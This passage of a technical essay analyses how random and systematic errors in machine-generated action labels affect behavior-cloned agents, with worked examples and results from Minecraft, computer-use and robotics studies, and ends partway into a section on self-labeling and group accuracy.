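Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a similar problem, in which the demonstrator follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action from a noise distribution. Ordinary cloning recovers this mixture, not the good policy. In one experiment, the task was to add 31 numbers step by step, and 20% of the demonstrator's actions were corrupted. Cloning did much worse than methods in which the demonstrator gave feedback on the learner's own attempts.

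The demonstrator in that experiment actually made the mistakes, so they affected every later step. An error in a machine label doesn't change the recording, in which the player took the correct action and the next frame shows its result. Machine labels should therefore do less damage than a demonstrator with the same error rate, at least during training.

Always taking the most likely action can also stop an agent from acting when it should. Suppose a player facing a door always opens it within about a second, but at an unpredictable moment. In any one frame, "do nothing" may be far more likely than pressing the key, so an agent that always chose the most likely action would wait forever. Sampling lets the agent open the door, but also makes it sometimes reproduce the label errors.

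Developers can compromise by sharpening the probabilities before sampling. In the example with three actions, squaring the policy's 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.55, 0.29 and 0.16, much closer to the demonstrator's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If developers know the error rate, they can reverse the formula and recover the demonstrator's probabilities. Sharpening without knowing the error rate may go too far and remove actions that the demonstrator took only rarely.

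Uniform errors also give every action a minimum probability of e/(K − 1), including actions that no demonstrator would take in that situation. With 20 actions and 10% errors, this minimum is about 0.5% per step. At 20 steps per second, an agent that samples its actions would take each of these about once every ten seconds. That may be harmless if the action is a jump, but not if it throws away an item. With a real labeling model, the rate for a particular action could be much lower or higher.

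### Scatter in continuous actions

For joint angles and other continuous actions, the equivalent of a random flip is scatter around the true value. Suppose each label is the true action a plus an error ε that averages zero in every situation and has variance σ². A policy that minimizes squared error then has an expected loss of:

E[(π − a − ε)²] = E[(π − a)²] + σ²

The added term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is still the demonstrator's average action in each situation, as it would be with clean labels. If labels for a joint angle scatter by 3 degrees, averaging 100 independent examples of the same situation reduces the error to 0.3 degrees.

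A policy that learns the full range of a demonstrator's actions also reproduces the random error in the labels, much as a policy that samples its key presses reproduces the wrong keys in its labels. If the demonstrator's movements have a standard deviation of 4 degrees and the labels add independent error with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the policy's movements will have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, because variances add.

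*Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (2025) gives an idea of how much such scatter could reduce reward. The researchers trained policies on clean demonstrations of a car-racing game, then added random noise to the policies' actions during testing. With a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, a policy built around general driving knowledge kept about 65% of its reward, while an ordinary cloned policy lost far more. Because the training labels were clean, the experiment shows how scattered actions affect reward, but not whether scattered labels would produce such actions.

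Errors that average zero elsewhere may not do so at the ends of the scale. If steering can't go beyond 1, a label for a car at full lock can be too low but never too high. The labels then understate sharp turns on average, and a policy trained on them will too.

### When the policy memorizes wrong labels

All these results assume that the policy averages over many labels for each situation. In a small dataset, a particular screen may appear only once. A large network can then lower its training loss by memorizing that screen's label, and if the label is wrong, it may repeat the error on similar screens. Taking the top action doesn't help in that case, because the memorized error may be the top action.

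Networks usually memorize random label errors late in training. Morin and colleagues, explaining why labeling is easy to learn, note that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. "Attack when a zombie is close" is a simple rule that fits thousands of frames, whereas random errors have no pattern, so the network has to fit them one by one. Each additional pass through the same data gives it another chance to do so. Stopping training early or collecting more video should therefore reduce memorization.

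The loss on held-out video with machine labels can show whether a policy is memorizing random label errors. The held-out labels have their own random errors, so memorizing the ones in the training set makes predictions worse and raises this loss. For the Minecraft policy, it kept falling even while the loss on the contractors' logged play rose. That pattern is hard to explain by memorized random errors. It could come from the policy learning the labeling model's recurring mistakes, or from a difference between the two sets of video.

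The amount of data supports the same conclusion. At 20 frames per second, 70,000 hours is about five billion frames, or ten for every parameter of the policy. The agent's results in the game also didn't noticeably decline as the loss rose, and further training on a narrower set of recordings worked better the longer the original training had run.

### Experiments with noisy labels

The cleanest test of this theory would be to train a policy on the same video with a known share of the action labels changed at random, but the available evidence is less direct.

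Baker and colleagues varied the quality of the labeling model by training it on different amounts of logged play. Each version labeled the same videos from the early part of the game, and the team trained a new policy on each set of labels. With less than 10 hours of logged play, the policies crafted nothing, and crafting tables appeared only at 50 hours or more. Crafting rates rose quickly up to about 100 hours, which costs about $2,000, and then improved little or not at all. The main labeling model had used almost 20 times as much play.

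The plateau could mean that the remaining errors were mostly random and the policy averaged them out, that more logged play no longer corrected the labeling model's recurring mistakes, or that the amount of video had become the main limit. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed every kind of error at once. It also measured only crafting, so it could have missed continued improvement in other behavior.

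Another experiment by the same developers suggests that a large amount of imperfectly labeled video can be more useful than a small amount of clean data. They trained some policies on up to 1,000 hours of contractors' play with logged actions, and others on 5,000 hours or more of web video with machine labels. Policies began to craft tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours. However, the two kinds of data came from different players, and the policy trained on the largest dataset used a larger network.

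*Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) found the reverse in a different setting, where a trained model adapts to new kinds of data by learning from machine labels. Performance fell much faster when the labels got worse than when there were fewer of them. The researchers suggest that wrong labels push the model in the wrong direction, so no update would be better than a bad one. More labels can make up for worse ones only if the errors cancel out, which may not happen when a model adapts to a stream of new data.

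In *PAVE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped labels that rate an action's quality rather than identify the action. Their robot policy learns from demonstrations and from its own attempts, including failures. A second model scores short sequences of actions from those attempts, labeling the best 30% for each task positive and the rest negative. The policy trains on both groups, with the label as an extra input that the developers set to "positive" when they run the robot.

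| Change to the quality labels | Success on LIBERO-Plus | Success on RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% flipped | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% flipped | 82.7% | 41.1% |
| Shuffled within each task | 81.7% | 39.6% |

Both benchmarks are simulated manipulation tasks with altered conditions, such as different lighting or camera positions. The figures are averages over five training runs. Shuffling the labels makes them uninformative and lowers performance on LIBERO-Plus by 5.3 percentage points. Flipping 10% of them lowers it by 3.2 points, about 60% as much.

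One likely reason for the steep drop is that negative labels are more common than positive ones. If 30 of 100 sequences are positive and 10% of the labels in each group are flipped, 3 positive sequences become negative and 7 negative ones become positive. Of the 34 sequences now labeled positive, 7, or about 21%, are mislabeled. With 20% flipped, the share is about 37%. A modest error rate can thus badly contaminate the smaller group, which the policy depends on when it acts. The same arithmetic applies to rare actions. If an action occurs in 1% of frames and 1% of all other frames are mislabeled as that action, about half the frames with that label don't show the action.

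Success didn't fall further partly because the developers left the demonstrations unchanged, and the policy trained on these three times as often as on its own attempts. Zhao and colleagues warn that the test covers only random errors and that systematic errors in rare situations, such as recovering from a mistake, are a separate risk.

Zhan, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency*, tested noise in another kind of label. They trained policies to imitate basketball players or a simulated running "cheetah" in a requested style, such as fast or slow. Simple programs assigned the style labels by comparing a measurement, such as average speed, with a threshold. The researchers added random noise to the measurements, which changed some labels, and then checked how often the policy produced the requested style.

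The policy's performance fell roughly in a straight line as more labels changed, but the percentage drop was smaller than the percentage of labels that were wrong. Noise is most likely to change a label when the player's speed is close to the threshold. Such mistakes are probably less harmful than labeling a sprint as slow, so the same number of errors spread evenly across all labels might have lowered performance more.

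## Systematic errors, which more data does not remove

Random errors average out with enough video, so the policy can still recover the demonstrator's behavior. Systematic errors shift the average that the policy learns, so more video only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

### Equal error rates, different policies

Suppose a program shows a confirmation dialog. In the videos, people click "OK" 70% of the time, press Escape 20% of the time and wait 10% of the time. One labeling model gets 20% of the labels wrong uniformly at random. By the earlier formula for uniform errors, an action that people take with probability p receives a fraction 0.1 + 0.7p of the labels.

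A second labeling model makes only one kind of mistake, labeling 92% of Escapes "wait". Its error rate is 0.92 × 20% = 18.4%, slightly lower than the first model's.

| Action | People in the videos | Policy learned with 20% uniform errors | Policy learned with 92% of Escapes labeled "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "OK" | 70% | 59% | 70% |
| Press Escape | 20% | 24% | 1.6% |
| Wait | 10% | 17% | 28.4% |

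The second model is more accurate, but a policy trained on its labels hardly ever presses Escape. With 100 examples of the dialog, the share of Escape labels would typically be within about 1.3 percentage points of 1.6%. With 10,000 examples it would typically be within about 0.13 points, so more data does not move it toward 20%.

The VideoAgentTrek detector missed 92% of key presses. Each miss leaves a gap in the data, not a "wait" label. If developers leave these gaps out of training, the policy learns to choose "OK" about 86% of the time, Escape 2% and waiting 12%, so Escape nearly disappears whether misses become gaps or "wait" labels.

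Always taking the most probable action doesn't help with systematic errors. Suppose everyone in the videos presses Escape to close another dialog. With the first labeling model, 80% of the labels are Escape, so an agent that takes the most probable action closes the dialog. With the second, 92% are "wait", so the agent leaves it open. Uniform errors would have to affect more than two thirds of the labels to cause the same failure.

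### Errors the policy can predict

An error is systematic for the policy only if something the policy sees predicts it. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, give a general formula for the probabilities that a classifier learns from noisy labels. Written for a policy, it is:

π̂(k | s) = Σ ηᵢₖ(s) · π*(i | s), summed over all true actions i

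Here ηᵢₖ(s) is the probability that action i receives label k in situation s. Causes of error missing from the policy's input enter the formula only through their average effect in that situation.

When the dialog is open, 18.4% of the labels change from Escape to "wait". The policy learns this shift even though nothing on the screen identifies which Escapes the labeling model will miss.

Errors in the scale of mouse movements can cancel out across players if the policy cannot tell the players apart. Suppose a labeling model reports movements 50% too large for half of the players and 50% too small for the rest, because the two groups use different sensitivity settings. If the two groups' recordings look the same and their true movements are alike, a policy that minimizes squared error learns the correct average. If the first group also uses a different screen layout, the policy learns to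 overshoot with that layout and undershoot with the other.

Giving a policy more context can therefore turn random errors into systematic ones. A single frame may not show anything about a player's settings, but a whole session may include the settings menu. Standard Intelligence built a video encoder that fits 1 hour and 40 minutes of screen recording into one million tokens. Such a long memory helps an agent with long tasks, but it also gives the policy more evidence about which recordings contain which errors.

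### Habits that come from the logged recordings

Even a perfectly trained inverse dynamics model can make systematic errors, because its labels depend partly on who made the logged recordings. Let μ(a | s) be the probability that those people take action a in situation s, and let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the action leads to s′. By Bayes' rule, the model learns:

h(a | s, s′) = μ(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a) / Σ μ(b | s) · p(s′ | s, b), summed over all actions b

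The first factor describes the habits of the people in the logged set, and the second describes the environment, which is the same for everyone. In *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) use this formula to argue that learning an inverse model is "ill-defined" unless one specifies whose actions it should predict. They make an exception for environments where each action has one certain result that no other action shares. In other environments, they conclude, the method has no general guarantee unless the logged actions come from the demonstrator.

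Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, derives the same formula and shows that the habits do no harm if the people in the videos behave like those in the logged set. In that case, the policy learns μ, which is correct.

If the two groups differ, the policy learns a mixture of their behavior. Take a group G of actions that have identical visible effects, and suppose that no action outside the group looks like them. The factor p(s′ | s, a) is then the same for every action in G and cancels, which leaves:

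h(a | s, s′) = μ(a | s) / μ(G | s)

The video shows how often someone took one of these actions, π*(G | s), but not which one. The policy therefore learns:

π̂(a | s) = π*(G | s) · μ(a | s) / μ(G | s)

When several actions have the same effect, the policy learns their total frequency from the people in the videos and the split among them from the people in the logged recordings. In the dialog example, suppose that a "Cancel" button closes the box exactly as Escape does. The people in the videos press Escape 20% of the time and never use the button, but the contractors who made the logged recordings click "Cancel" three times as often as they press Escape. The policy learns to click "Cancel" 15% of the time and to press Escape 5% of the time.

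More web video makes the 20% more precise, and more recordings from the same contractors make the three-to-one ratio more precise, but neither corrects the ratio. A test on held-back contractor recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same habits that distort the labels for the web videos make the predictions for the contractors as good as possible. The bound that Morin and colleagues proved does not apply here because it assumes that one expert produced both the contractor recordings and the web videos.

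Actions that look alike on the screen can have different consequences, so confusing them can do more harm than swapping "Cancel" for Escape when the two do the same thing. For example, when someone closes a document, the program may ask whether to save the changes. If the person answers from the keyboard, the window disappears whichever answer they give. Contractors working on practice files may usually discard their changes, while people working on their own files usually save them. A labeling model trained on the contractors' actions would label most of those people's answers "don't save", and a policy trained on those labels would learn to discard work about as often as the contractors did.

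Partial evidence for one action may not outweigh the contractors' strong habit of using another. Suppose the cursor is far from the "Cancel" button when the box closes, which is three times as likely after Escape as after a click. If the contractors click "Cancel" nine times as often as they press Escape, a click is still three times as likely as Escape. A labeling model that outputs the most probable action would then label all of these events as clicks.

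The survey *Agentic World Modeling* describes the underlying assumption, that a unique or nearly unique action connects any two states, and notes that it fails when several actions have the same outcome or when outcomes are random. Some developers collect the logged set without people to keep human habits out of it. In the simulated tasks used by Torabi and colleagues, the agent moved at random, so a labeling model would split its guesses evenly among actions that look alike. An even split removes the contractors' preferences but may be just as far from what the demonstrator does.

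Data collected by a script also reflects the script's fixed choices. For *Watch and Learn*, a program browsed the web and chose clicks about 45% of the time, scrolls 20%, mouse movements 15%, releases of the mouse button 10%, typing 8% and waiting 2%. The developers then removed transitions in which fewer than 50 pixels changed, unless the action was a wait. Every transition with an almost unchanged screen was therefore labeled "wait" in the training data, even though waits were the rarest action. A model trained on this data will probably label any action without a visible effect as "wait", including a click that a slow program hasn't yet responded to.

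When several other sequences of actions would have looked the same, the developers always chose the shortest. Their labels also include no keyboard shortcuts, such as the one for undo, because web browsing data rarely captures them. The developers note that most shortcuts have an equivalent in a menu or toolbar, so an agent may complete nearly as many tasks without them. But a policy trained only on these labels can't learn a shortcut, however often people in the videos use it.

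### Errors concentrated in a few situations

Even when the overall error rate is low, most labels can be wrong in some situations. If 10% of all labels are wrong and all the errors fall in situations that make up one eighth of the data, 80% of the labels in those situations are wrong. An agent that always takes its most probable action may then fail in those situations and act correctly everywhere else.

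Oyen and colleagues worked out how much noise a classifier can tolerate before its top answer becomes wrong. For noise that depends only on the true class, the limit is n/(n + 1) if errors spread evenly over n wrong labels. If all the errors for a class go to a single wrong label, the limit is 50%, however many classes there are. The second labeling model in the dialog example exceeds this limit for Escape, which it labels "wait" 92% of the time.

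When label noise depends on the situation, a low overall error rate does not guarantee accuracy. One study tested this on artificial data made up of points on a plane, each belonging to one of ten overlapping clusters. The researchers corrupted the training labels in several ways and trained a small neural network on each version. The most harmful noise affected the points farthest from the borders between classes and gave each one its most plausible wrong label. It lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, whereas the network tolerated much higher rates of uniform noise.

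Errors far from a border do more damage than errors near one, because they create a new border in the wrong place, whereas the right answer near an existing border is already uncertain. This suggests that labeling errors harm a policy most in situations where nearly all demonstrators do the same thing. The experiment measured only whether the top answer was right, so it doesn't show how an agent that samples its actions would behave.

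A network can learn such errors as if they were part of the task. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, found evidence of this in Clothing1M, a set of one million clothing images in 14 categories with many wrong labels. If the errors depended only on the true category, a network could do no better than recognize every garment and predict the most common label for its category. Using a confusion matrix for the dataset, they calculated that such a network would disagree with at least 38% of held-out labels. They trained a network on half of the images, and it disagreed with only 16% of the labels on the other half. Under that assumption, the probability of a result this good was below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. The network had learned to predict many of the wrong labels from the images.

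The same reasoning applies to action labels. In the first section's invented game with three actions, the minimum error calculated from the confusion matrix is 7.2%. A policy that disagreed with only 5% of held-out machine labels must therefore have learned some of the labeling model's errors. Disagreement above 7.2% would not show whether the policy had learned them, because people's choices are hard to predict even with perfect labels.

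Networks also learn systematic errors earlier in training than random ones. Chen and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits and small photographs. To create errors that depended on the image, they trained a network on clean labels, found the images it most often confused with another class, and gave them that class's label. At the same error rate, networks fitted these labels more easily than uniformly random ones, but reached a much lower best accuracy on clean test images. On the digits, test accuracy began to fall very early in training. Stopping early therefore protects less against systematic errors than against random ones, whose memorization it limits.

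Deleting the wrong labels may not be enough either, even if developers could find them all. Chen and colleagues point out that when errors depend on the situation, the correctly labeled examples no longer represent the original data. If the labeling model misses Escape equally often everywhere, the remaining 8% still show when people press it, and developers can give those examples more weight. But if it misses every Escape in one program, no examples of Escape in that program remain.

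Label errors are also harder to correct in rare situations. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) finds that methods for training on noisy labels often succeed for examples that appear many times but have a substantial chance of failing for rare ones. For example, if a majority vote decides between two possible labels and each vote has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, a situation that appears once has a 30% chance of ending up with the wrong label. The chance falls to about 22% with three appearances and to under 2% with 25. More video helps only if it contains more examples of the rare situation, so even random errors can persist in a larger dataset.

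### When a policy outgrows its labels

A model trained on another model's labels can become more accurate than the model that produced them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, comparable to GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

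One explanation is that the stronger model already learned much of the task in its earlier training. The labels then mainly indicate which task to perform, and the correct rule is easier to learn than the weak model's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) formalizes part of this explanation. Its bounds apply when the stronger model can't reproduce the weak model's mistakes without also making mistakes on similar examples that the weak model got right.

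For continuous actions, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) puts a number on the improvement. In the limit of unlimited data, and with each distance an average of squared differences, the result is:

distance(policy, truth) ≤ distance(labels, truth) − distance(policy, labels)

The inequality holds if the set of functions the student can learn contains the true function and every weighted average of the set's members. The student that fits the labels best is then the point in this set closest to the labels, and the inequality follows from the geometry of right and obtuse triangles.

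Suppose the labels for a joint angle have a typical error of 5 degrees, or a squared error of 25. If the trained policy still differs from the labels by a typical 4 degrees, its own squared error is at most 25 − 16 = 9, or a typical error of 3 degrees. The policy improves on the labels by the part of their error that it can't fit. If it can fit all of the error, the bound stays at 5 degrees, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

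Given enough data, a policy can't fit random scatter in the labels, but some policies can fit a systematic error. Suppose a labeling model misses Escape in one program but finds it in many others with similar dialogs. A policy that treats all these dialogs alike may learn to press Escape in every one. A larger policy, or one trained on more video from that program, may learn to leave out Escape there, so more data could make the agent worse. If the labeling model misses Escape everywhere, as in the dialog example, the policy has no correct examples to generalize from.

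The language experiments differ from action labeling in two ways. First, the weak labeler in those experiments had no information that the student lacked, whereas an inverse dynamics model uses what happened after the action. A policy is therefore less likely to identify a person's action more accurately than its labeler, although it may still learn what people usually do. Second, the student started with extensive knowledge of language. Some computer-use agents also start from a pretrained model, but Standard Intelligence trained FDM-1 without one, so its policy has to learn what sensible computer use looks like mostly from the machine labels.

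### Two labeling models, one set of videos

*Watch and Learn* compares good and bad action labels fairly directly. Its developers collected 53,125 tutorial videos and labeled them twice, once with their inverse dynamics model and once with the method of an earlier system, TongUI, which prompts an existing computer-using agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, to name each action.

The developers tested both on 600 web transitions with known actions, 100 of each type. They counted an answer as correct only if details such as the click position or typed text were also right.

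| Action | Inverse dynamics model | TongUI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 95% | 72% |
| Release | 90% | 67% |
| Scroll | 93% | 75% |
| Type | 86% | 71% |
| Wait | 97% | 88% |
| Move | 89% | 61% |
| Average | 91.7% | 72.3% |

They then trained two models on each set of labels, UI-TARS itself and Qwen 2.5-VL 7B, a general model for images and text that had not specialized in using computers. The benchmarks measure the share of tasks an agent completes, on Windows for WindowsAgentArena and on Ubuntu for OSWorld. Only the differences within each row matter here.

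| Agent and benchmark | Before training | With the 72.3% labels | With the 91.7% labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |
| UI-TARS, OSWorld | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen, OSWorld | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |

The better labels helped in all three cases. The worse labels helped Qwen a little and harmed UI-TARS on both benchmarks.

Qwen's results look like the effect of random errors, which make the data less useful but not harmful. With the better labels, Qwen completed 3.3% of OSWorld tasks after training on 10,000 videos, 4.9% after 25,000 and 13.0% after all 53,125. With the worse labels, it completed 5.4% after training on the full set, about as many as it would with the better labels and roughly half the videos.

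UI-TARS became worse after training, which a loss of value in the data can't by itself explain, because less valuable data should still produce a gain, only a smaller one. Systematic errors would explain the decline, because they teach an agent to do the wrong thing in situations it used to handle correctly. But random errors could also lower the score of an already fairly good agent by making it less decisive. Harm from further training in general is a weaker explanation, since UI-TARS improved when it trained on the same videos with better labels.

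UI-TARS produced the worse labels itself, which also complicates the comparison. Its labeling mistakes probably resemble its mistakes as an agent, so training on them would reinforce errors it already tended to make. It also had little to learn from labels that reflected its own knowledge. Qwen had neither problem, and its initial performance was so low that it could learn even from flawed examples. The harm to UI-TARS may therefore have come more from training on its own labels than from their 72.3% accuracy.

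Another test in *Watch and Learn* avoids this complication. The developers gave labeled videos to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as worked examples in the prompt, without training either model on them. On OSWorld, the worse labels lowered o3's score from 21.8% to 21.1% and Claude's from 43.9% to 43.4%, while the better ones raised them to 24.3% and 45.5%. Video frames without any actions left both scores unchanged. UI-TARS showed the same pattern, but decreases of 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

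The accuracy figures are also uncertain. The test transitions came from the same automated web browsing that produced the inverse dynamics model's training data, which gave the model an advantage over TongUI's method. The gap may be smaller on tutorials for desktop programs. The developers suggest that the worse labels did more harm on Windows because UI-TARS is weaker there and so labels Windows videos less accurately. This is plausible, but a test on web pages can't confirm it.

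The figures also don't show what kind of errors each model made. With 72% accuracy for clicks, the wrong clicks could be scattered around the right button, or they could keep landing on the same wrong one. A useful experiment would be to corrupt the better labels at random until they were also 72.3% accurate, then train UI-TARS on them. If the model still improved, the harm from TongUI's labels would have to come from the kind of errors rather than their number.

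### Machine labels compared with contractors' logs

While developing FDM-1, Standard Intelligence trained some models on machine-labeled actions and others on actions logged by contractors. It tested them repeatedly during training, with 5,000 attempts per task each time. The machine-labeled data came from a far larger collection of video, and the models trained on it did better at hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating interface controls. On typing and verbal tasks, they also improved, but more slowly than the models trained on the contractors' logs. The company attributes the slower improvement to noise from its labeling model.

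The difference between tasks is consistent with the causes of labeling errors. The cursor's movement is visible in nearly every frame, so errors in its labels are probably small and mostly cancel out. Individual keystrokes are harder to infer, and one wrong key can spoil a word. If 2% of keystrokes are wrong, about 10% of five-letter words contain an error.

Random errors should slow a policy's improvement, because they increase the amount of data it needs. Systematic errors should eventually stop the improvement below the level that clean labels allow. The published curves can't show which effect is occurring, because there was so little contractor data that training soon began to repeat it, and the company cut the curve for that data short.

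The two datasets also contain different recordings. People in web videos may type less than the contractors did, or type different things, and either could slow learning even with perfect labels. On mouse tasks, the greater variety of the web videos may have outweighed harm from labeling errors. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the footage, the company could train two models on the contractors' recordings, one with the logged actions and one with machine labels for the same frames.

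## How labeling can amplify a bias already in the data

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more imbalanced than the data it learned from. "Bias" here means any uneven split, harmful or not. For example, if people close a dialog box with Escape 60% of the time, an agent that learns from them and does so 90% of the time has amplified their habit. Labeling can amplify a bias even when the labeling model's probabilities are exactly right, because the imbalance can grow when developers turn those probabilities into labels, choose which labels to keep, or train on them again.

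### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a measure for photographs of people doing various activities. For an activity o and a gender g, the bias score is the share of the activity's images that show that gender:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′), summed over both genders

Here c is a count of images. Amplification is the rise in this score from the training data to the model's predictions on new images, for the gender each activity leans toward. Women appeared in 66% of the cooking images in the training data, but the model predicted a woman in 84% of the new ones, an amplification of 0.18. The average over all activities was 0.05.

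This score mixes two errors. A model may see a kitchen and guess that the person is a woman, or see a woman and guess that she is cooking. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separate the two. Only one direction applies to a policy, which predicts actions from situations and never the reverse. For a situation A and an action T, the difference to measure is:

Δ = P(policy takes T | A) − P(people take T | A)

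The measure averages Δ over all pairs of situations and actions, after reversing its sign wherever people take T less often in A than they do overall. Suppose people press Escape 60% of the time in one program's dialog and 40% of the time in another's, and the two dialogs are equally common. A policy that presses it 80% and 20% of the time scores 0.2. A policy that presses it 80% and 60% of the time presses it 20 percentage points too often in both programs, but scores zero because the gap between them hasn't grown. Developers therefore also need to compare how often the policy and people take each action in each situation.

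A score of zero means only that the policy matches the people it copied, including their bad habits. Wang and Russakovsky also found that the score can vary a lot between equally accurate training runs, so they recommend reporting confidence intervals.

In a reanalysis of predictions that Zhao and colleagues published in 2017, the model classified 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. Moving the cutoff between "man" and "woman" until the predicted share matched the true one reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. The network stayed the same, so nearly all the measured amplification came from the step that turned its scores into answers.

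### Keeping only the most likely label

Labeling has the same step. Labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities preserve the split between actions that look alike, while top-choice labels remove the less common action. In the earlier example of a closing dialog, suppose people use Escape 60% of the time and "Cancel" 40% of the time. If the model's probabilities are right, random draws keep the 60–40 split, while top-choice labels mark every case as Escape, however much video there is.

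In this example, partial evidence reduces the effect abruptly, once the evidence is more than 60% accurate. Suppose the cursor's position points to the right action 55% of the time. When it points to "Cancel", Escape is still more likely (0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, against 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22), so every label is still Escape. If the position is right 70% of the time, the most likely label follows it, and Escape gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the labels, slightly below its true share of 60%. Drawing labels at random according to the correct probabilities gives Escape 60% of the labels on average, however accurate the clue is, because those probabilities average out to the true shares.

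Developers can also train the policy without sampling labels. Morin and colleagues define the policy's loss using all of the labeling model's probabilities, which gives the same expected value as the loss on sampled labels but without the chance variation. The robot labels in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* are sampled at random, like those of Baker and colleagues. Torabi and colleagues instead use the labeling model's top choice, which can amplify a split between two actions whenever they look alike.

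Sampling can also introduce errors if the labeling model predicts each key separately, as the Minecraft model does. If Escape has a probability of 0.6 and "Cancel" 0.4, sampling them separately would label 24% of the closing dialogs with both actions and another 24% with neither. Each action would keep its correct frequency, but the dialogs labeled with neither would seem to close by themselves.

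The Minecraft policy originally had this problem too. In an example from its developers, half of all players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that decides on each of the four keys separately can at best press each one half the time. It then produces each real combination only 1 time in 16, and presses no keys just as often. The developers switched to a network that predicts most of the keys jointly. When they compared the two versions, the one with separate keys was idle far more often, even though neither was trained on any idle frames. The policy's design alone can therefore create behavior that is missing from the labels.

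A policy whose output is too simple can also lose a rare behavior that the labels preserve. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that when each behavior in a dataset follows a bell curve, cloning produces a sum of the curves' parameters, weighted by how often each behavior appears. If 90% of the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle and 10% steer right, the cloned policy will be close to a policy that always steers left, rather than steering right a tenth of the time.

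### Discarding uncertain labels and idle frames

Developers often improve a machine-labeled dataset by removing labels the model is unsure of. This raises accuracy, but it also removes a larger share of rare and ambiguous actions, because the model is more often unsure of them. Suppose a set of videos contains 900 clicks and 100 key presses, and the labeling model is more than 90% confident about 80% of the clicks and 20% of the key presses. Keeping only the confident labels leaves 720 clicks and 20 key presses. Even if every remaining label is correct, key presses have fallen from 10% of the data to 2.7%.

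A confidence cutoff can also remove every example of a situation from the training data. The labeling model never assigns a probability above 0.6 to either way of closing the dialog, so a cutoff of 0.7 removes all the examples of closing it, and the policy gets no training on how to do so.

Frames in which nothing happens are the other common target. Players were idle in 35% of frames, but Baker and colleagues found that an early version of their policy was often idle in 95% or more. This large amplification was measured in an actual policy, but it isn't clear that labeling caused it. They don't attribute it to the labels, and their comparison of network designs suggests that predicting keys separately was one cause. The figure also comes from the agent's own play, where its earlier actions determine what it sees next.

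To fix this, they deleted idle frames before cloning. They compared deleting all idle frames, only runs of 3 or more, and only runs of 21 or more. Deleting idle frames generally increased the rate at which the agent crafted items, and deleting only runs of 3 or more worked slightly better than the other two options. They had already trained their largest models with every idle frame deleted before they found this out.

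Deleting idle frames also removes deliberate waiting. Suppose a player always reads a message for 19 frames, just under a second, and presses a key to dismiss it in the 20th. The press makes up 5% of the labels for that screen. Both stricter rules delete the wait, so the press becomes 100% of the labels and the policy learns to dismiss the message at once. The rule that deletes only runs of 21 or more idle frames keeps the wait.

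The filter can also make a labeling error worse. In the earlier confirmation dialog, 70% of people's actions are "OK" and 20% are Escape, but the labeling model marks 92% of the Escapes as "wait". Deleting everything labeled "wait" leaves about 98% "OK" and 2% Escape. With correct labels, the same filter would leave 78% and 22%. The false waits are mislabeled Escapes, so removing them also removes most of the examples of Escape.

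### Models that learn from their own labels

A model that trains on labels it produced itself can make its mistakes worse, while a fixed labeling model only repeats them. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this problem, known as confirmation bias, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. When a model trains on its wrong predictions, it becomes more confident in them and harder to correct.

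A network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes from a few clean labels. It labeled the rest of the photographs itself and updated those labels after each pass through the data.

| Training method | Error with 500 clean labels | Error with 4,000 clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels only | 43.6% | 19.3% |
| Network's own labels added | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| Own labels, with blended images | 32.1% | 7.2% |
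| Own labels, with blended images and at least 16 clean labels per batch | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The first row comes from a different set of test images and a slightly different training setup, so comparison with it is rough, but the network's own labels seem to have hurt when it started with 500 clean labels and helped when it started with 4,000. Blending pairs of images and their labels made the network less certain of its wrong answers. With 500 clean labels, a batch of 100 would otherwise include only about one clean label, so guaranteeing 16 gave the network steady correction. The drop in UI-TARS's performance after it trained on its own labels may be a single round of the same process.

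Average accuracy can improve while accuracy for some groups falls. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) compares three models on each group: a baseline trained on a few clean labels, a model also trained on machine labels, and an ideal model trained on clean labels for all the data.

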